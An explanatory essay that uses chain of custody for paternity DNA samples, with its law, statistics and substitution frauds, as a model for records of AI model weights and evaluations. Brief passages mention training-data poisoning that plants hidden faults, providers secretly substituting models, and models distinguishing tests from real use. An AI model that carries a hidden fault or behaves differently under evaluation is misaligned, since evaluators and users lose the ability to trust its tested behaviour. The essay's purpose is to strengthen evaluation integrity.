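# Chain of custody for genetic samples as a model for records of AI model weights and evaluation data

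## Custody, genetic samples, model weights and evaluation sets

Chain of custody is the documented history of who collected, held, moved and tested an item, so that others can trust it is still the same item. Police forces keep this history for physical evidence, and laboratories keep it for DNA samples that may be used in court. *Chain of Custody*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, lists the usual contents: each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of each collection or transfer, and the purpose of the transfer.

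The record matters because a correct analysis of the wrong item gives a wrong answer, usually with no sign of trouble. A laboratory can measure DNA flawlessly and still name the wrong father if the cells came from somebody else. Progress Educational Trust's *Intended parents of child born through surrogacy submitted misleading DNA test* reports that in the English surrogacy case Re J, a grandmother sent in her own sample in place of the child's. People who test AI models face the same problem, because a safety report describes how one model answered one set of questions and is little guide to any other model. In April 2025, for instance, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking and released a different version.

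Both are cases of substitution: putting a different item in place of the one a record names, by fraud or by mistake.

### Four questions

Before relying on a test result, a court or a regulator needs answers to four questions:

1. Did the collector take the right item?
2. Has the item changed since then?
3. Who held it between collection and test?
4. Did the laboratory or evaluator do the test competently?

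Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. A seal can keep a swab unchanged for years even if the swab came from the wrong man, and a sample can spoil in a hot van even if every courier is recorded. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Autosomal DNA relationship testing (accessible)* (2026), guidance for the criminal courts of England and Wales, addresses each question separately: a photograph or an official's determination to establish who gave the sample, tamper-evident seals, unique labels with a log of movements, and accreditation of the laboratory against an international standard.

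The questions overlap in one way. The list of holders is useful largely because each holder could have altered or swapped the item, so the list is partly indirect evidence that nothing changed.

### How a paternity test works

Human cells carry DNA in 23 pairs of chromosomes, with one of each pair from the mother and one from the father. A paternity test covers only a few short stretches of this DNA. The Royal Society's *Forensic DNA analysis* (2025), a primer for judges, explains that each stretch lies at a fixed place, called a locus, where a block of usually four DNA letters, such as GATA, repeats several times in a row. This is called a short tandem repeat (STR). The number of repeats differs between people, and each version is called an allele, so the version with thirteen repeats is allele 13. Everyone has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent, and the two may be the same.

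The laboratory copies the chosen stretches of DNA many times, sorts the copies by length in an electric field and reads the repeat counts. The list of paired numbers is the person's STR profile. Laboratories in England and Wales use 16 loci and a marker for sex.

A child gets one allele from each parent at every locus, so it should share at least one with each of them. Suppose a child has alleles 6 and 9 at some locus and the mother has two 9s. The 6 must have come from the father. A man with alleles 7 and 8 could not have supplied it, so geneticists count that locus as a mismatch. A match at one locus is weak evidence of paternity, because many unrelated men will happen to have the right allele. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Forensic characteristics and genetic variations of Han Chinese population in Shenzhen* that the locus TPOX would rule out only about 30% of men who are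 not the father, while the more varied Penta E would rule out about 82%.

One mismatch also does not prove that a man is not the father, because repeat counts sometimes change between parent and child through mutation. The Regulator's figures for fathers range from 14 mutations in 499,646 transmissions at the locus D1S1656 to one in about 230 at D12S391. In paternity cases with strong genetic support, Wu and colleagues found 30 mutations in 2,514 transmissions across 23 loci, so roughly one parent-child pair in 84 showed a mutation. Laboratories therefore usually declare an exclusion only when they find at least two or three mismatches. With fewer, the Regulator requires them to account for the mismatched locus rather than drop it, either by further testing or by including the small probability of a mutation in the calculation.

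### From matches to a probability

When the profiles are compatible, the laboratory calculates a likelihood ratio, often called the paternity index. It compares how probable the genetic findings are if the tested man is the father with how probable they are if the father is a man drawn at random from a reference population. A witness before the New York Family Court (1997) described that population as men of the tested man's own ethnic background.

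The simplest case is one where the mother's profile shows which allele the father must have supplied. If that allele has frequency *p* in the population, a random father passes it on with probability *p*. The tested man passes it on with probability 1 if he has two copies and 0.5 if he has one, so the index is 1/*p* or 0.5/*p*. *Early noninvasive prenatal paternity testing by targeted fetal DNA analysis* uses the same rule for its own kind of marker. The combined index is the product of the indexes for independently inherited loci.

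Here is an invented family, with real allele frequencies from Wu and colleagues:

| Locus | Allele the father must have supplied | Frequency | Copies the man has | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPOX | 8 | 0.5506 | 1 | 0.91 |
| TH01 | 6 | 0.1105 | 1 | 4.52 |
| CSF1PO | 13 | 0.0865 | 2 | 11.56 |
| D10S1248 | 12 | 0.0722 | 1 | 6.93 |

The product is about 329, so the findings are about 329 times as probable if this man is the father as they are if a random man is. The TPOX index is below 1 even though the man has the required allele, because the allele is so common that a random man would pass it on slightly more often than he would.

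A likelihood ratio is not yet a probability of paternity. That also takes a prior, the probability of paternity before anyone looks at the DNA. With prior π and ratio *LR*, Bayes' theorem gives

probability = (*LR* × π) / (*LR* × π + 1 − π).

With a prior of 0.5 this comes to 329/330, or 99.7%. The same DNA gives 97.3% with a prior of 0.1 and 77% with a prior of 0.01. Washington State Legislature's *Genetic testing results* fixes the prior at 0.5 by statute and requires a probability of at least 99% and a combined index of at least 100 to identify a genetic parent. The invented man meets this standard with four loci but would fail with only the first three. The Forensic Science Regulator instead tells laboratories to report the ratio and leave out the final probability. Real tests use many more loci and usually produce far larger ratios. *Application of Probabilistic Genotyping Software to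 Paternity Cases Involving Low-Template DNA* (Riem, Chierto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italian guidelines suggest a ratio of 10,000 for proof of paternity in court.

Some weaknesses of paternity testing lie in the comparison itself. Without the mother's profile, the laboratory often cannot tell which allele came from the father; Riem and colleagues note that true fathers then score lower and unrelated men pass more easily. Relatives are even harder to exclude because they are genetically more similar to the father than a random man is. In simulated tests without the mother, *The risk of false inclusion of a relative in parentage testing* found that a sibling of the child was not excluded as the father 19% of the time, and a cousin 0.5%.

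The ratio does not account for substitution. The Royal Society's primer gives three possible explanations for a match between two profiles: both came from the same person, a second person happens to have the same profile, or somebody made an error in sampling or processing. The usual calculation weighs only the first two. Suppose a paternity laboratory arrives at a ratio of one billion, the highest the Regulator allows it to report. Suppose also that swapped or mislabelled samples would make one in every 10,000 men who are not the father appear to match, a rate invented for this example. The chance of a false match is then about one in 10,000, so the ratio should be about 10,000. The laboratory could raise that ratio only through better custody, not by testing more loci.

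### Weights, checkpoints and evaluation sets

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes how an optimisation program takes a network design and a measure of error, then searches for the weights that minimise that error on the training data. Large models have many billions of weights, stored as files.

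Developers save those files repeatedly, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights and alters them, often to suit a particular task or to change how the model responds to dangerous requests. The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, separates pre-trained weights, weights from intermediate checkpoints and weights of fine-tuned models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of improvement to work done after the initial training, so the later stages matter more than they used to. One product name can cover a whole series of checkpoints, and a report that gives only the name doesn't identify which one the evaluator tested. Some experimenters specify the checkpoint with an explicit rule. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), where Claude edits the weights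 of a smaller model, the instructions state that the last saved weights count, even if an earlier attempt was better.

Quantisation means storing weights at lower precision. The small model in that experiment has 752,393,024 weights, which fill about 1.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each and half that at 8 bits. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so each weight is rounded to the nearest one. The quantised model takes fewer resources to run and mostly behaves as before, but its weights are different and its answers can differ too.

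An evaluation set is the collection of questions, answers and scoring code used to test a model. It includes the code because changing the scoring rule can change a result, just as changing the questions can. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of 42 tasks, is a carefully described example. Its developers ran every model on one frozen version of the test software with one fixed random seed, and computed scores from a hashed log of each run rather than from the model's own account. They also disclose that GPT-6.1-sol attempted only 38 of the tasks, and that they accessed it through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to models.

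Knowing that the weights and questions were the right ones does not fully identify what an evaluator tested. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tested models through different software interfaces and treats each result as describing a model together with its interface. A provider's safety filter blocked 28 runs of Claude Haiku 5.5, and each blocked run scored zero, so the model's low scores partly reflect the filter.

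Bengio and colleagues also note that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. An evaluator may therefore have the right checkpoint, unaltered, and still draw the wrong conclusion from testing it. This is a problem with the competence of the test, which a custody record cannot fix.

### Access through an API

Most outsiders never hold a model's weights. They send text to the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API) and get text back, sometimes with the probability the model assigned to each word. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines model substitution as a provider using a different model from the one it advertises and claims to use. The replacement may be a smaller model of the same family, a quantised or fine-tuned version, or another company's model. The obvious motive is to save money, but a provider may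 also reroute requests because one version is overloaded. In either case, Cai and colleagues argue, benchmark results obtained through the API are no longer valid for the named model.

"The same model" is harder to define for an API than for a file. Two files are the same if every bit matches, but a user of an API sees only the model's behaviour. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of how to detect substitution, points out that an honest provider may run the advertised model with different settings from the auditor's. An auditor who treats every difference as substitution will therefore accuse honest firms.

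### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short value computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, and the slightest change gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file. Anyone who noted the hash of a checkpoint in January can therefore recompute it in June to check whether the file has changed. The hash does not show who made the file or whether it was the right file in January.

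A digital signature ties a file to a signer. The signer holds two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. A program combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If the check succeeds, someone with access to the private key signed exactly that file. This identifies the signer only if the signer kept the private key secret and the reader knows whose public key it is. A valid signature does not show that the file contains what it is supposed to contain, because a developer can sign the wrong checkpoint.

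### Theft and poisoned training data

Theft of a model's weights is a different threat from substitution. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the evaluator still tests the right model and the safety report still describes it. The harm is that someone else can now run the model, and the remedy is to keep the files secret.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. The developer then trains a model that has a hidden fault from the start. Because the resulting checkpoint is genuine, its hash will match and its signature will be valid, so finding the fault requires examining the training data or the model's behaviour.

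## What the law of paternity testing requires of a sample

English law has set rules for taking paternity samples since March 1972. When a civil court has to decide who a child's parents are, the *Family Law Reform Act 1969* allows it to direct scientific tests and name the people who should give samples. *The Blood Tests (Evidence of Paternity) Regulations 1971* cover what happens between the court's direction and the laboratory's report. In 1971, the sampler, who takes the sample and vouches for whose it is, had to be a doctor or an officially appointed tester.

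### The procedure in England and Wales

The court supplies a direction form for each person it wants tested, and the sampler may not take a sample without one. A child under 16 comes with an adult, who identifies the child to the sampler. Regulation 6 then sets out the procedure. In the original version the steps were:

1. The sampler checks that the form carries a recent passport-sized photograph of the person, taken full face and without a hat.
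2. The person signs a declaration that the form and the photograph are theirs, and the sampler witnesses the signature. The accompanying adult signs for a child.
3. The person consents in writing, or whoever has care of the child does.
4. The sampler takes the blood, puts it in a container and labels it with the person's full name, age and sex. The sampler signs the label, and so does the person tested or the accompanying adult.
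5. The sampler records on the form that he or she has taken the sample, with the date.

The sampler must complete all of this with one person before starting on the next, so a man's blood and a child's blood are never on the desk unlabelled at the same time.

The samples and forms then go to the tester by special delivery post or by hand. The carrier may not be one of the people tested or anyone who came with them. An AI developer that both picks a checkpoint and delivers it to the evaluator is doing what these rules forbid a possible father to do.

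Regulation 6 does not require a passport or other identity document. A man could send a friend in his place, and the friend would get through every step if he brought a photograph of himself and signed a false declaration. They could still be caught later, because the tester returns the forms to the court with the report, and the mother may notice that the photograph shows the wrong man. The 1969 Act also makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to impersonate someone for a court-directed test or knowingly bring the wrong child.

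A photograph is a weaker check on a baby's identity because babies' looks change quickly, and the original rules did not require one for children under 12 months. The court relied instead on the adult who brought the child, and that adult could be a party to the dispute.

### Later amendments

*The Blood Tests (Evidence of Paternity) (Amendment) Regulations 2001* extended the rules from blood to other bodily samples. They also removed the requirement that the person tested sign the label, so only the sampler has signed it since. The explanatory note gives no reason for the change. The second signature had been a useful check because anyone who relabelled a container would have had to forge the tested person's signature.

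*The Blood Tests (Evidence of Paternity) (Amendment) Regulations 2008* strengthened other steps by requiring a photograph of everyone tested, including babies, and a "tamper-proof" container. Samples sent by post must go by a signed-for service.

By 2015 most samples were mouth swabs, which people can take without medical training. *The Blood Tests (Evidence of Paternity) (Amendment) Regulations 2015* therefore opened the role of sampler to people whom a tester has appointed and trained and, in some cases, to trained officers of Cafcass, the service that advises family courts about children. A Cafcass officer watches the person take their own swab, or watches the accompanying adult swab a child.

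The laboratories had doubts about supervised self-sampling. The Ministry of Justice's *DNA Testing in private family law (children) cases* (2015) reports nine responses to a consultation. Only three respondents accepted the practice, and all three attached conditions. The others worried mainly about badly taken samples, and some raised the possibility of fraud. The Ministry responded by promising training, monitoring and independent samplers with no personal interest in the result. It also argued that the wide sale of home kits, which are not meant for legal use, gives confidence that people can collect their own samples reliably. At most, those sales suggest that people can swab a cheek properly, which doesn't establish that a sample came from the right person.

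Some respondents suggested that a colleague might need to witness the sampling. The Ministry rejected this as an unnecessary cost and complication. In the same document it defines chain of custody as the paperwork, photographs and envelopes that let a laboratory "be sure who the sample belongs to". That seems too strong, since the laboratory sees only what the sampler sends and must trust the sampler about the rest. The Home Office is stricter about DNA evidence for visas and passports. According to the government page *Get a DNA test*, an independent witness must take the sample and check photo identification, such as a passport or driving licence.

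### Labels and seals in New South Wales

The New South Wales Government's *Children (Equality of Status) Act 1976—Regulation* (1995), now of historical interest, required packaging that shows whether anyone has interfered with it. This is more practical than requiring a tamper-proof envelope, which would be hard to make. The regulation carried these rules over from 1979 without substantive changes, so the state required such seals nearly three decades before England required tamper-proof containers.

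The laboratory sent the sampler new containers and labels. The sampler labelled the empty container, put the blood into it in front of the person tested or their representative, and then sealed it. Anyone inspecting the container had to be able to see whether somebody had opened it, removed any part of the label or altered the writing. The label gave the person's name, age and sex, the date and time, the court's case number and the sampler's signature.

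Two further rules made substitution harder. The sampler signed partly on the photograph and partly on the paper beneath it, so a replacement photograph would break the signature. The same sampler took samples from all parties to a case unless the court directed otherwise, and so might notice if one man appeared twice under different names.

A seal cannot show whose blood is in a container, so the tester's report form referred to "the blood in the container bearing the name" of the person. The tester reported on the container's contents and attached the sampler's report, in which the sampler vouched for whose blood it was. The rules call the declaration Form 2 and the sampler's report Form 3, but the numbers are reversed on the printed forms.

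### The five items in the United States

The Uniform Parentage Act is a model law that US states can adopt in whole or in part. The Maine Legislature's *An Act To Implement the Recommendations of the Family Law Advisory Commission* reproduces its section 504 together with the drafters' official comment. Under that section, a laboratory establishes a reliable chain of custody by documenting five items:

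1. the names and photographs of the people who gave specimens;
2. the names of the people who collected them;
3. the places and dates of collection;
4. the names of the people who received them at the laboratory;
5. the dates of receipt.

These five items allow a court to admit the results without hearing a witness. Someone from the laboratory must also sign the report under penalty of perjury, and the court then accepts it as genuine without further proof. Delaware enacted the list almost word for word, as Justia's *§ 8-504 Report of genetic testing* (2020) shows. The revised model law, *UPA 2017 Final Act*, keeps all five items but moves them to section 505.

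Following the list is sufficient but not compulsory. According to the official comment, civil trials need "only a minimal showing" that the chain is reliable, and the drafters wanted to keep out arguments modelled on criminal cases. A party can fill a gap with a sworn statement or other testimony. The comment gives the example of a dead man whose sample comes from a coroner's office, where the records of who held the body can replace a photograph of him.

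This light standard fits the federal law behind it, which Congress wrote to make child support easier to collect. The Social Security Administration's *Requirement of Statutorily Prescribed Procedures to Improve Effectiveness of Child Support Enforcement* says states must admit results from an approved laboratory without a witness to explain how the laboratory obtained them, unless a party objects in time. The federal provision lists no custody documents, so the model law's drafters wrote the five items themselves.

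The five items document the start and end of the sample's journey. They don't record who carried the sample in between, whether the seal was intact on arrival, or what happened inside the laboratory. If a swab took nine days to arrive, the dates would show the delay but not where the swab had been. In English criminal cases, by contrast, the Forensic Science Regulator expects a chain of custody that runs from when the sample is taken to when the evidence is presented in court.

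| | England and Wales, as amended | New South Wales, 1995 | Uniform Parentage Act's five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Attached to the court's form | Fixed to the sampler's report and signed across the edge | Included in the laboratory's documents |
| Signature on the label | Sampler | Sampler | Not listed |
| Seal | "Tamper-proof" container | Must reveal opening | Not listed |
| Transport | Signed-for post, or by hand but not by the people tested or their companions | Most reasonable and expeditious means | Not listed |

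Some states have different requirements. New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, requires the person tested, or a guardian, to sign a confirmation of the identity details (*Parentage/Identity Testing*, 2020). California law, as published on FindLaw, relies partly on a statement that the laboratory's ordinary procedures ensure proper identification of samples. That statement describes the laboratory's routine, so it is only indirect evidence about any particular swab.

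### Who accredits the laboratories

Legislators try to ensure competent testing mainly by requiring an accredited laboratory, one that an outside body has assessed against a published standard. The Uniform Parentage Act names AABB, formerly the American Association of Blood Banks, as an accrediting body and also allows others that the US health department designates. As of December 2000 the department had not formally designated any, according to the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Uniform Parentage Act*. An official's 1997 memorandum had only identified AABB and a society for tissue typing as suitable. The 2017 drafters dropped the society because it no longer accredited parentage laboratories.

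AABB revises its standards every two years, and it also trains sample collectors and keeps a list of them for its laboratories. It announced the additions in its 17th edition in November 2025, and the edition took effect on 1 January 2026. As AABB (2025) describes them, laboratories must now:

- have plans to identify threats to the integrity of samples and to their technology and communication systems;
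- monitor critical technology, with defined checks that it works as expected;
- follow the current terms of service of any public database they use;
- say so in a genetic genealogy report if it relies on public profiles of people whose identity nobody has verified.

The last of these concerns reference samples, which are samples of known origin that a laboratory compares with a doubtful one. A DNA profile that a stranger uploaded under some name may be accurate, but its origin is not known in this sense.

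England used to approve individual testers instead of laboratories. According to the explanatory notes to section 82 of the Child Support, Pensions and Social Security Act 2000, that system was weak because nobody regulated the conditions in testers' laboratories or could review a tester's suitability after appointment. Since 2001, only accredited bodies have been allowed to carry out court-directed tests.

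A laboratory now needs two approvals. A recognised national or regional body must first accredit it to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The laboratory then applies to join the list that the Ministry of Justice keeps on behalf of the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts. Under the conditions in *Get laboratory accreditation to carry out paternity tests*, the laboratory must follow the 1971 Regulations and may not use intermediaries. It should keep DNA samples for six months and records for 12 months.

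The statute covers only tests that a court has directed under the 1969 Act. *Get a DNA test* goes further, warning that courts will not accept results from laboratories outside this list. Family Law's *Court directed paternity testing*, written when an earlier department kept the list, notes that parties who agree to submit DNA evidence without a court's direction need not use a listed laboratory.

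### Objections and second tests

Under Regulation 6, nobody may challenge a report "solely on the grounds" that the sampler broke the procedure in that regulation, and none of the three amendments changed this rule. A missing date or an unsigned label is therefore not enough to defeat a report.

A good argument for the rule is that a sampler's mistake usually doesn't affect the DNA, and without the rule a man could escape a correct result by finding a blank box on a form. But a breach of procedure may be the only trace a substitution leaves. If the sampler never compared the man with his photograph, a party who suspects an impostor may have little other evidence. The rule is most defensible if a court treats the breach as a reason to look further.

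Under English law, a party can obtain a written explanation from the tester with the court's permission. The party can also call the tester or the sampler as a witness and cross-examine them, normally by giving notice within 14 days of receiving the report. The limit in regulation 6 applies only to breaches of that regulation, so it does not protect a report if, for example, the man himself carried the samples to the laboratory.

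In the United States, whether a party can challenge a paternity test often depends on a deadline. The 2017 model law has a suggested deadline of 14 days after a party receives the report for objecting to its admission, and the party must give specific grounds. Under the rule that the D.C. Council publishes, a party in the District of Columbia has 45 days from the date the court mails the results to object to the testing procedures, and waives any such objection by missing the deadline.

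Once an admitted test has identified a man as the genetic father, the 2017 model law lets him challenge the result only with another genetic test that excludes him or identifies another possible father. The court must order additional testing if he asks for it and pays in advance. Federal law requires child-support agencies to offer further testing on the same terms. Colorado's statute, in the version on FindLaw, allows the same laboratory or a different one to do the second test.

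A second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes, but retesting the same swab will not reveal that the wrong person gave it. If a man sent his brother to give the swab, both laboratories will get the brother's profile, and their agreement will make the wrong result look more certain. Only a fresh sample, taken by someone who checks the man's identity, would reveal the substitution. Neither the model law's section on additional testing nor the federal provision specifies a fresh sample.

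The 1969 Act gives no comparable right to a second test, although the court can vary its direction. In 2015 Cafcass was considering a second round of sampling, by someone the tester appointed, in cases where the first samples did not prove paternity. This would help catch a father who avoided a finding of paternity by sending an unrelated friend to give the sample, but not a false match, because there would be no second round if the first samples appeared to prove paternity.

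### Compliance

These laws and standards describe what samplers and laboratories should do but give no figures on how often they do it. Much of the paperwork also comes from the person whose conduct is in question. In New South Wales, for example, the sampler certified having "strictly observed" the procedures. An American collector can record a name, place and date for every specimen without ever looking at the faces of the people tested, so a complete record is weak evidence that the collector checked anyone's identity.

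Accreditation bodies inspect laboratories partly for this reason, and they find lapses. The July 2018 issue of the AABB newsletter, which carried Wenk, Davis and Baird's *Proposed Parentage Calculations in Cases with a Chimera* (2018), also had an item on common failures to meet AABB's standards.

The Ministry's guidance commits it to reviewing every laboratory on the English list each year. But letters collected in HM Courts and Tribunals Service's *Ministry of Justice Accredited List for Court-Directed Paternity Tests* (2024) show that officials automatically extended every laboratory's status eight times between June 2021 and December 2024, while they worked on a simpler application process. In 2021 they also waived the usual renewal form. Two of the letters gave an expiry date of 31 April, which does not exist, and officials sent the last letter almost seven weeks after the previous extension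 had expired.

Because of the delay, a place on the list was weaker evidence of a recent check by the Ministry than the guidance implied. The delay did not affect the laboratories' ISO/IEC 17025 certificates, which other bodies issue, so it is not evidence that any laboratory did poor work. In July 2026 the list had the same 12 laboratories as an earlier copy of *Get a DNA test* that gave April 2025 as the review date. The new review date was October 2026.

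## Cases of substituted samples and measured laboratory error

The court rules on photographs, labels and samplers protect only the tests that follow them. Companies also sell paternity tests that let customers collect the samples at home, and in 2023 an English couple used one to mislead a family court.

### The grandmother's swab in Re J

Mr and Mrs P, the couple in Ms Justice Henke's (2025) judgment *J (A child) (Surrogacy: Adoption Order)*, had agreed with a surrogate, Ms T, that she would carry a child conceived with Mr P's sperm. Ms T also had sex with another man around the time of conception, and he was the genetic father of the baby, J, who was born in February 2023. The couple applied for a parental order, which would have made them J's legal parents, but the law allows such an order only if at least one applicant is a genetic parent.

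In July 2023 the officer reporting to the court told the couple they would need a DNA test. They bought a "Peace of Mind" test from a company called NorthGene and collected the swabs themselves. NorthGene reported a probability of more than 99.999% that Mr P was J's father.

Mr P had swabbed his own cheek. His mother was supposed to swab the baby but swabbed herself. Henke found that Mr P saw her do it and knew the report was a sham when he submitted it, and that Mrs P had gone out to distance herself from the swap. All three probably knew by then that Mr P was very unlikely to be the father. The judge also found that the couple chose this test because they probably knew that nobody independent would watch them take the samples, not because of its price.

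NorthGene's report carried a warning that it could not be used for legal purposes. Mrs P deleted that warning and the words "Peace of Mind", and the couple knowingly submitted the edited version. In a court-directed test, the laboratory sends its report to the court, so the parties cannot edit it first.

The edit achieved little, because the reporting officer knew what kind of test it was and asked for another in which a third party would take the samples. The couple delayed the second test for months and tried to withdraw their application. In July 2024 a court-approved laboratory, AlphaBiolabs, found 14 mismatches between Mr P and J and excluded him as the father.

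### How the court found out which test was right

Fourteen mismatches are far too many to result from mutation. But they did not show which test was wrong, because a swapped sample in either one could have caused them.

In March 2025 J's solicitor sent the AlphaBiolabs report to NorthGene, which compared the profiles. The man's profile was the same in both tests but the child's was different, so the "child" samples came from two different people. NorthGene also noticed that somebody had altered its report. It could compare the profiles only because it still had its own some 20 months after the test, when the Ministry of Justice asks laboratories on its list to keep them for 12.

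NorthGene told the court that it does the same laboratory work whether or not a test is for legal use. A legal test adds a sample taker and a chain of custody. Both laboratories had therefore analysed the DNA correctly, and the wrong result came entirely from the sample collection.

The court also consulted Denise Syndercombe Court, a professor of genetics at King's College London. In May 2025 she advised that the two reports did not contain enough information to say confidently which was correct, and suggested an independent test that ideally included J's mother or Mr P's mother. A maternity test that July showed with high certainty that Ms T was J's mother, and the child's profile matched the AlphaBiolabs profile at every marker the two tests shared. The grandmother admitted the swap two weeks later.

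Henke still allowed the couple to adopt J, because that was best for the child. Welstead (2026) comments in *Lies beget lies* that the court did not consider any of the deceit heinous enough to deny J a secure life with the couple. The 1969 Act's offence of impersonation did not apply to the swap, because no court had directed the first test.

### Why the DNA could not reveal the swap

Mr P and his mother are parent and child, so the two samples NorthGene received shared an allele at every locus, as a father's and child's should. An STR profile does not show which of two people is older. The sex marker could not reveal the substitution either, because J and her grandmother are both female.

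The likelihood ratio is also the same whichever of the two people is treated as the parent. Suppose the man has alleles 7 and 9 at some locus, the supposed child has 6 and 9, and there is no sample from the child's mother. Let *q*, *r* and *p* be the population frequencies of alleles 6, 7 and 9.

- If he is her father, he passes on the 9 half the time and her mother supplies the 6, so her profile has probability *q*/2. For an unrelated girl it is 2*pq*. The ratio is 1/(4*p*).
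- If she is his mother, she passes on the 9 half the time and his father supplies the 7, so his profile has probability *r*/2. For an unrelated man it is 2*pr*. The ratio is again 1/(4*p*).

If allele 9 has a frequency of 0.1, the ratio is 2.5 either way. Testing more loci would have made the grandmother look even more like Mr P's daughter.

A sample from Ms T would almost certainly have exposed the swap. The supposed child would have needed to share an allele with her at every locus too, and an unrelated woman would normally share none at several loci. Ms T had given too little material for a prenatal test in December 2022 and had refused to give more.

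NorthGene told the court that, given the genetic results, the donor of the false "child" sample had to be a close female relative of Mr P, such as his mother, another daughter or possibly a sister, or else the daughter of an identical twin brother.

### Two frauds in front of a sampler

Watching the collection would have stopped J's grandmother, but it does not stop everyone. *Mixed Buccal Cells in a Paternity Case* (Martinez-Gonzalez, Martinez-Espin and colleagues, 2006) describes a man who cheated on a paternity test at the University of Granada after staff had checked his identity. The staff put the man, the mother and the child in separate rooms and asked them to rinse their mouths with water before a trained person swabbed them. The man rinsed in a small bathroom, and before the swabbing he put a small plastic bag of saliva into his mouth. He later said the saliva was his wife's. The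 child was from an affair, and he wanted the test to exclude him as the father.

*Intentional Mixed Buccal Cell Reference Sample in a Paternity Case* (Martinez-Gonzalez, Lorente and colleagues, 2007) describes a man whose sample showed extra peaks at most loci, which suggested a mixture of two people's DNA. At the sex marker, his X peak was much higher than his Y peak. The two should be about the same height because a man has one X and one Y chromosome. A second technician repeated the analysis and got the same result, and the swabs and storage paper were clean. The laboratory concluded that he had probably put something in his mouth and called him back for another sample. He agreed to give one, and then unexpectedly confessed.

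The trick was unlikely to work, because adding somebody else's cells did not remove his own. His profile was still the stronger of the two, and the paternity index was 157,415. Martinez-Gonzalez and colleagues argue that a deliberate mixture should never lead to a wrong result, though it may cause a delay. That seems slightly too confident, because a large amount of another man's saliva could have hidden his profile without changing the sex marker result.

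A laboratory staff member now stays with the donor throughout, including during the rinse. According to the university's news site, Canal UGR, many protocols for taking saliva have since required donors to rinse in front of a witness.

John Schneeberger, a doctor in Saskatchewan, Canada, admitted the facts set out in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Schneeberger* (Dawson, 2003). He drugged and sexually assaulted a woman on 31 October 1992. When the police investigated, he surgically inserted a tube of another person's blood into his arm, and the blood sample taken on 16 November came from that tube. In January 1993 the police learned that the DNA in the sample did not match the semen from the attack. Prosecutors had agreed to wait for this result before charging him, and they did not charge him until January 1998.

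The record of that blood sample could have correctly included all five items that the Uniform Parentage Act lists, since the right man attended, somebody drew the blood from his arm, and the date was correct. An evaluator who tests an AI model through its developer's API faces a similar problem, because the answers come from the right company but not necessarily from the model it named.

Another sample of his blood, taken in 1993, also tested negative. In 1997 his wife reported him for assaulting her daughter, and a court ordered new tests. Forensic Files Now's *What Happened to Dr. John Schneeberger?* (2018) reports that these included his hair and blood from his finger, and that they matched the semen from the 1992 attack. The new tests worked because they sampled parts of his body where he had not hidden anything. The blood in the tube had come from one of his patients. A jury convicted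 him in November 1999, and he received a six-year sentence.

### How many swaps go unnoticed

Nobody can tell from these cases how often people swap samples, because a successful swap produces an ordinary report and people discover it only if something else makes them look. In Re J, they looked because an official insisted on a second test, but most people who buy a home test have no official to insist on one.

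Counting the discovered swaps doesn't establish how many occurred. If a company carries out 10,000 home tests and later learns of two swaps, those two could be 2% of 100 swaps or 10% of 20.

The discovered cases are also a biased selection, because swaps that please everyone involved are probably the least likely to be noticed. A mother who knows who the father is will probably dispute a test that wrongly excludes him, and Schneeberger's victim knew who had attacked her. In Re J, everyone who took part in the first test wanted it to show a match, so none of them would have complained.

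A laboratory could estimate the rate of substitution by choosing past customers at random and taking fresh samples from them under observation, but people who had cheated would be the most likely to refuse.

Some laboratories check identity again after a match. When a profile in its DNA database matches evidence from a crime, the North Carolina State Crime Laboratory compares a thumbprint taken with the original DNA sample against the person's fingerprints on file. The police then obtain a warrant for a new sample, which the laboratory also tests. These checks protect people from a false match, but they would not catch an offender who got somebody else's DNA filed under his name, because his own crimes would not produce a match to check.

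### Contamination by staff

Laboratories know more about contamination, the presence of foreign DNA in a sample. Many European countries keep an elimination database of DNA profiles from police officers, laboratory workers and others who may touch evidence by accident. If a profile from a crime scene matches one in the database, the likely explanation is contamination.

*Forensic DNA elimination databases in Europe* (Nogel, Pádár and Kovács, 2025) collects figures from seven countries. The United Kingdom had found 2,811 contamination events by April 2023 and deleted 2,145 crime-scene profiles from its national database. The study calculates cases per 1,000 staff profiles for four other countries. The last two columns below show the same rate for 2023 alone, calculated from the study's annual counts.

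| Country | Staff profiles | All recorded cases | Per 1,000 profiles | Cases in 2023 | Per 1,000 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | about 3,900 | 1,235 | 317 | 168 | 43 |
| Germany | about 2,600 | 194 | 75 | 40 | 15 |
| Poland | 9,028 | 403 | 45 | 81 | 9 |
| Finland | 2,794 | 64 | 23 | 32 | 11 |

The national totals cover different periods. The Czech count includes years before 2018, while the Finnish count starts in 2020 and the German count in 2021. Czechia looks about 14 times worse than Finland on these totals, but in 2023 alone the highest rate was about five times the lowest, and Poland's rate was below Finland's.

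Even the figures for a single year are a poor guide to quality. Nogel and colleagues warn that countries differ in their detection methods and in what they have to report. They still recommend cases per 1,000 profiles as a standard measure, but that rate would fall without any change in contamination if a police force added the profiles of 5,000 officers who never visit crime scenes.

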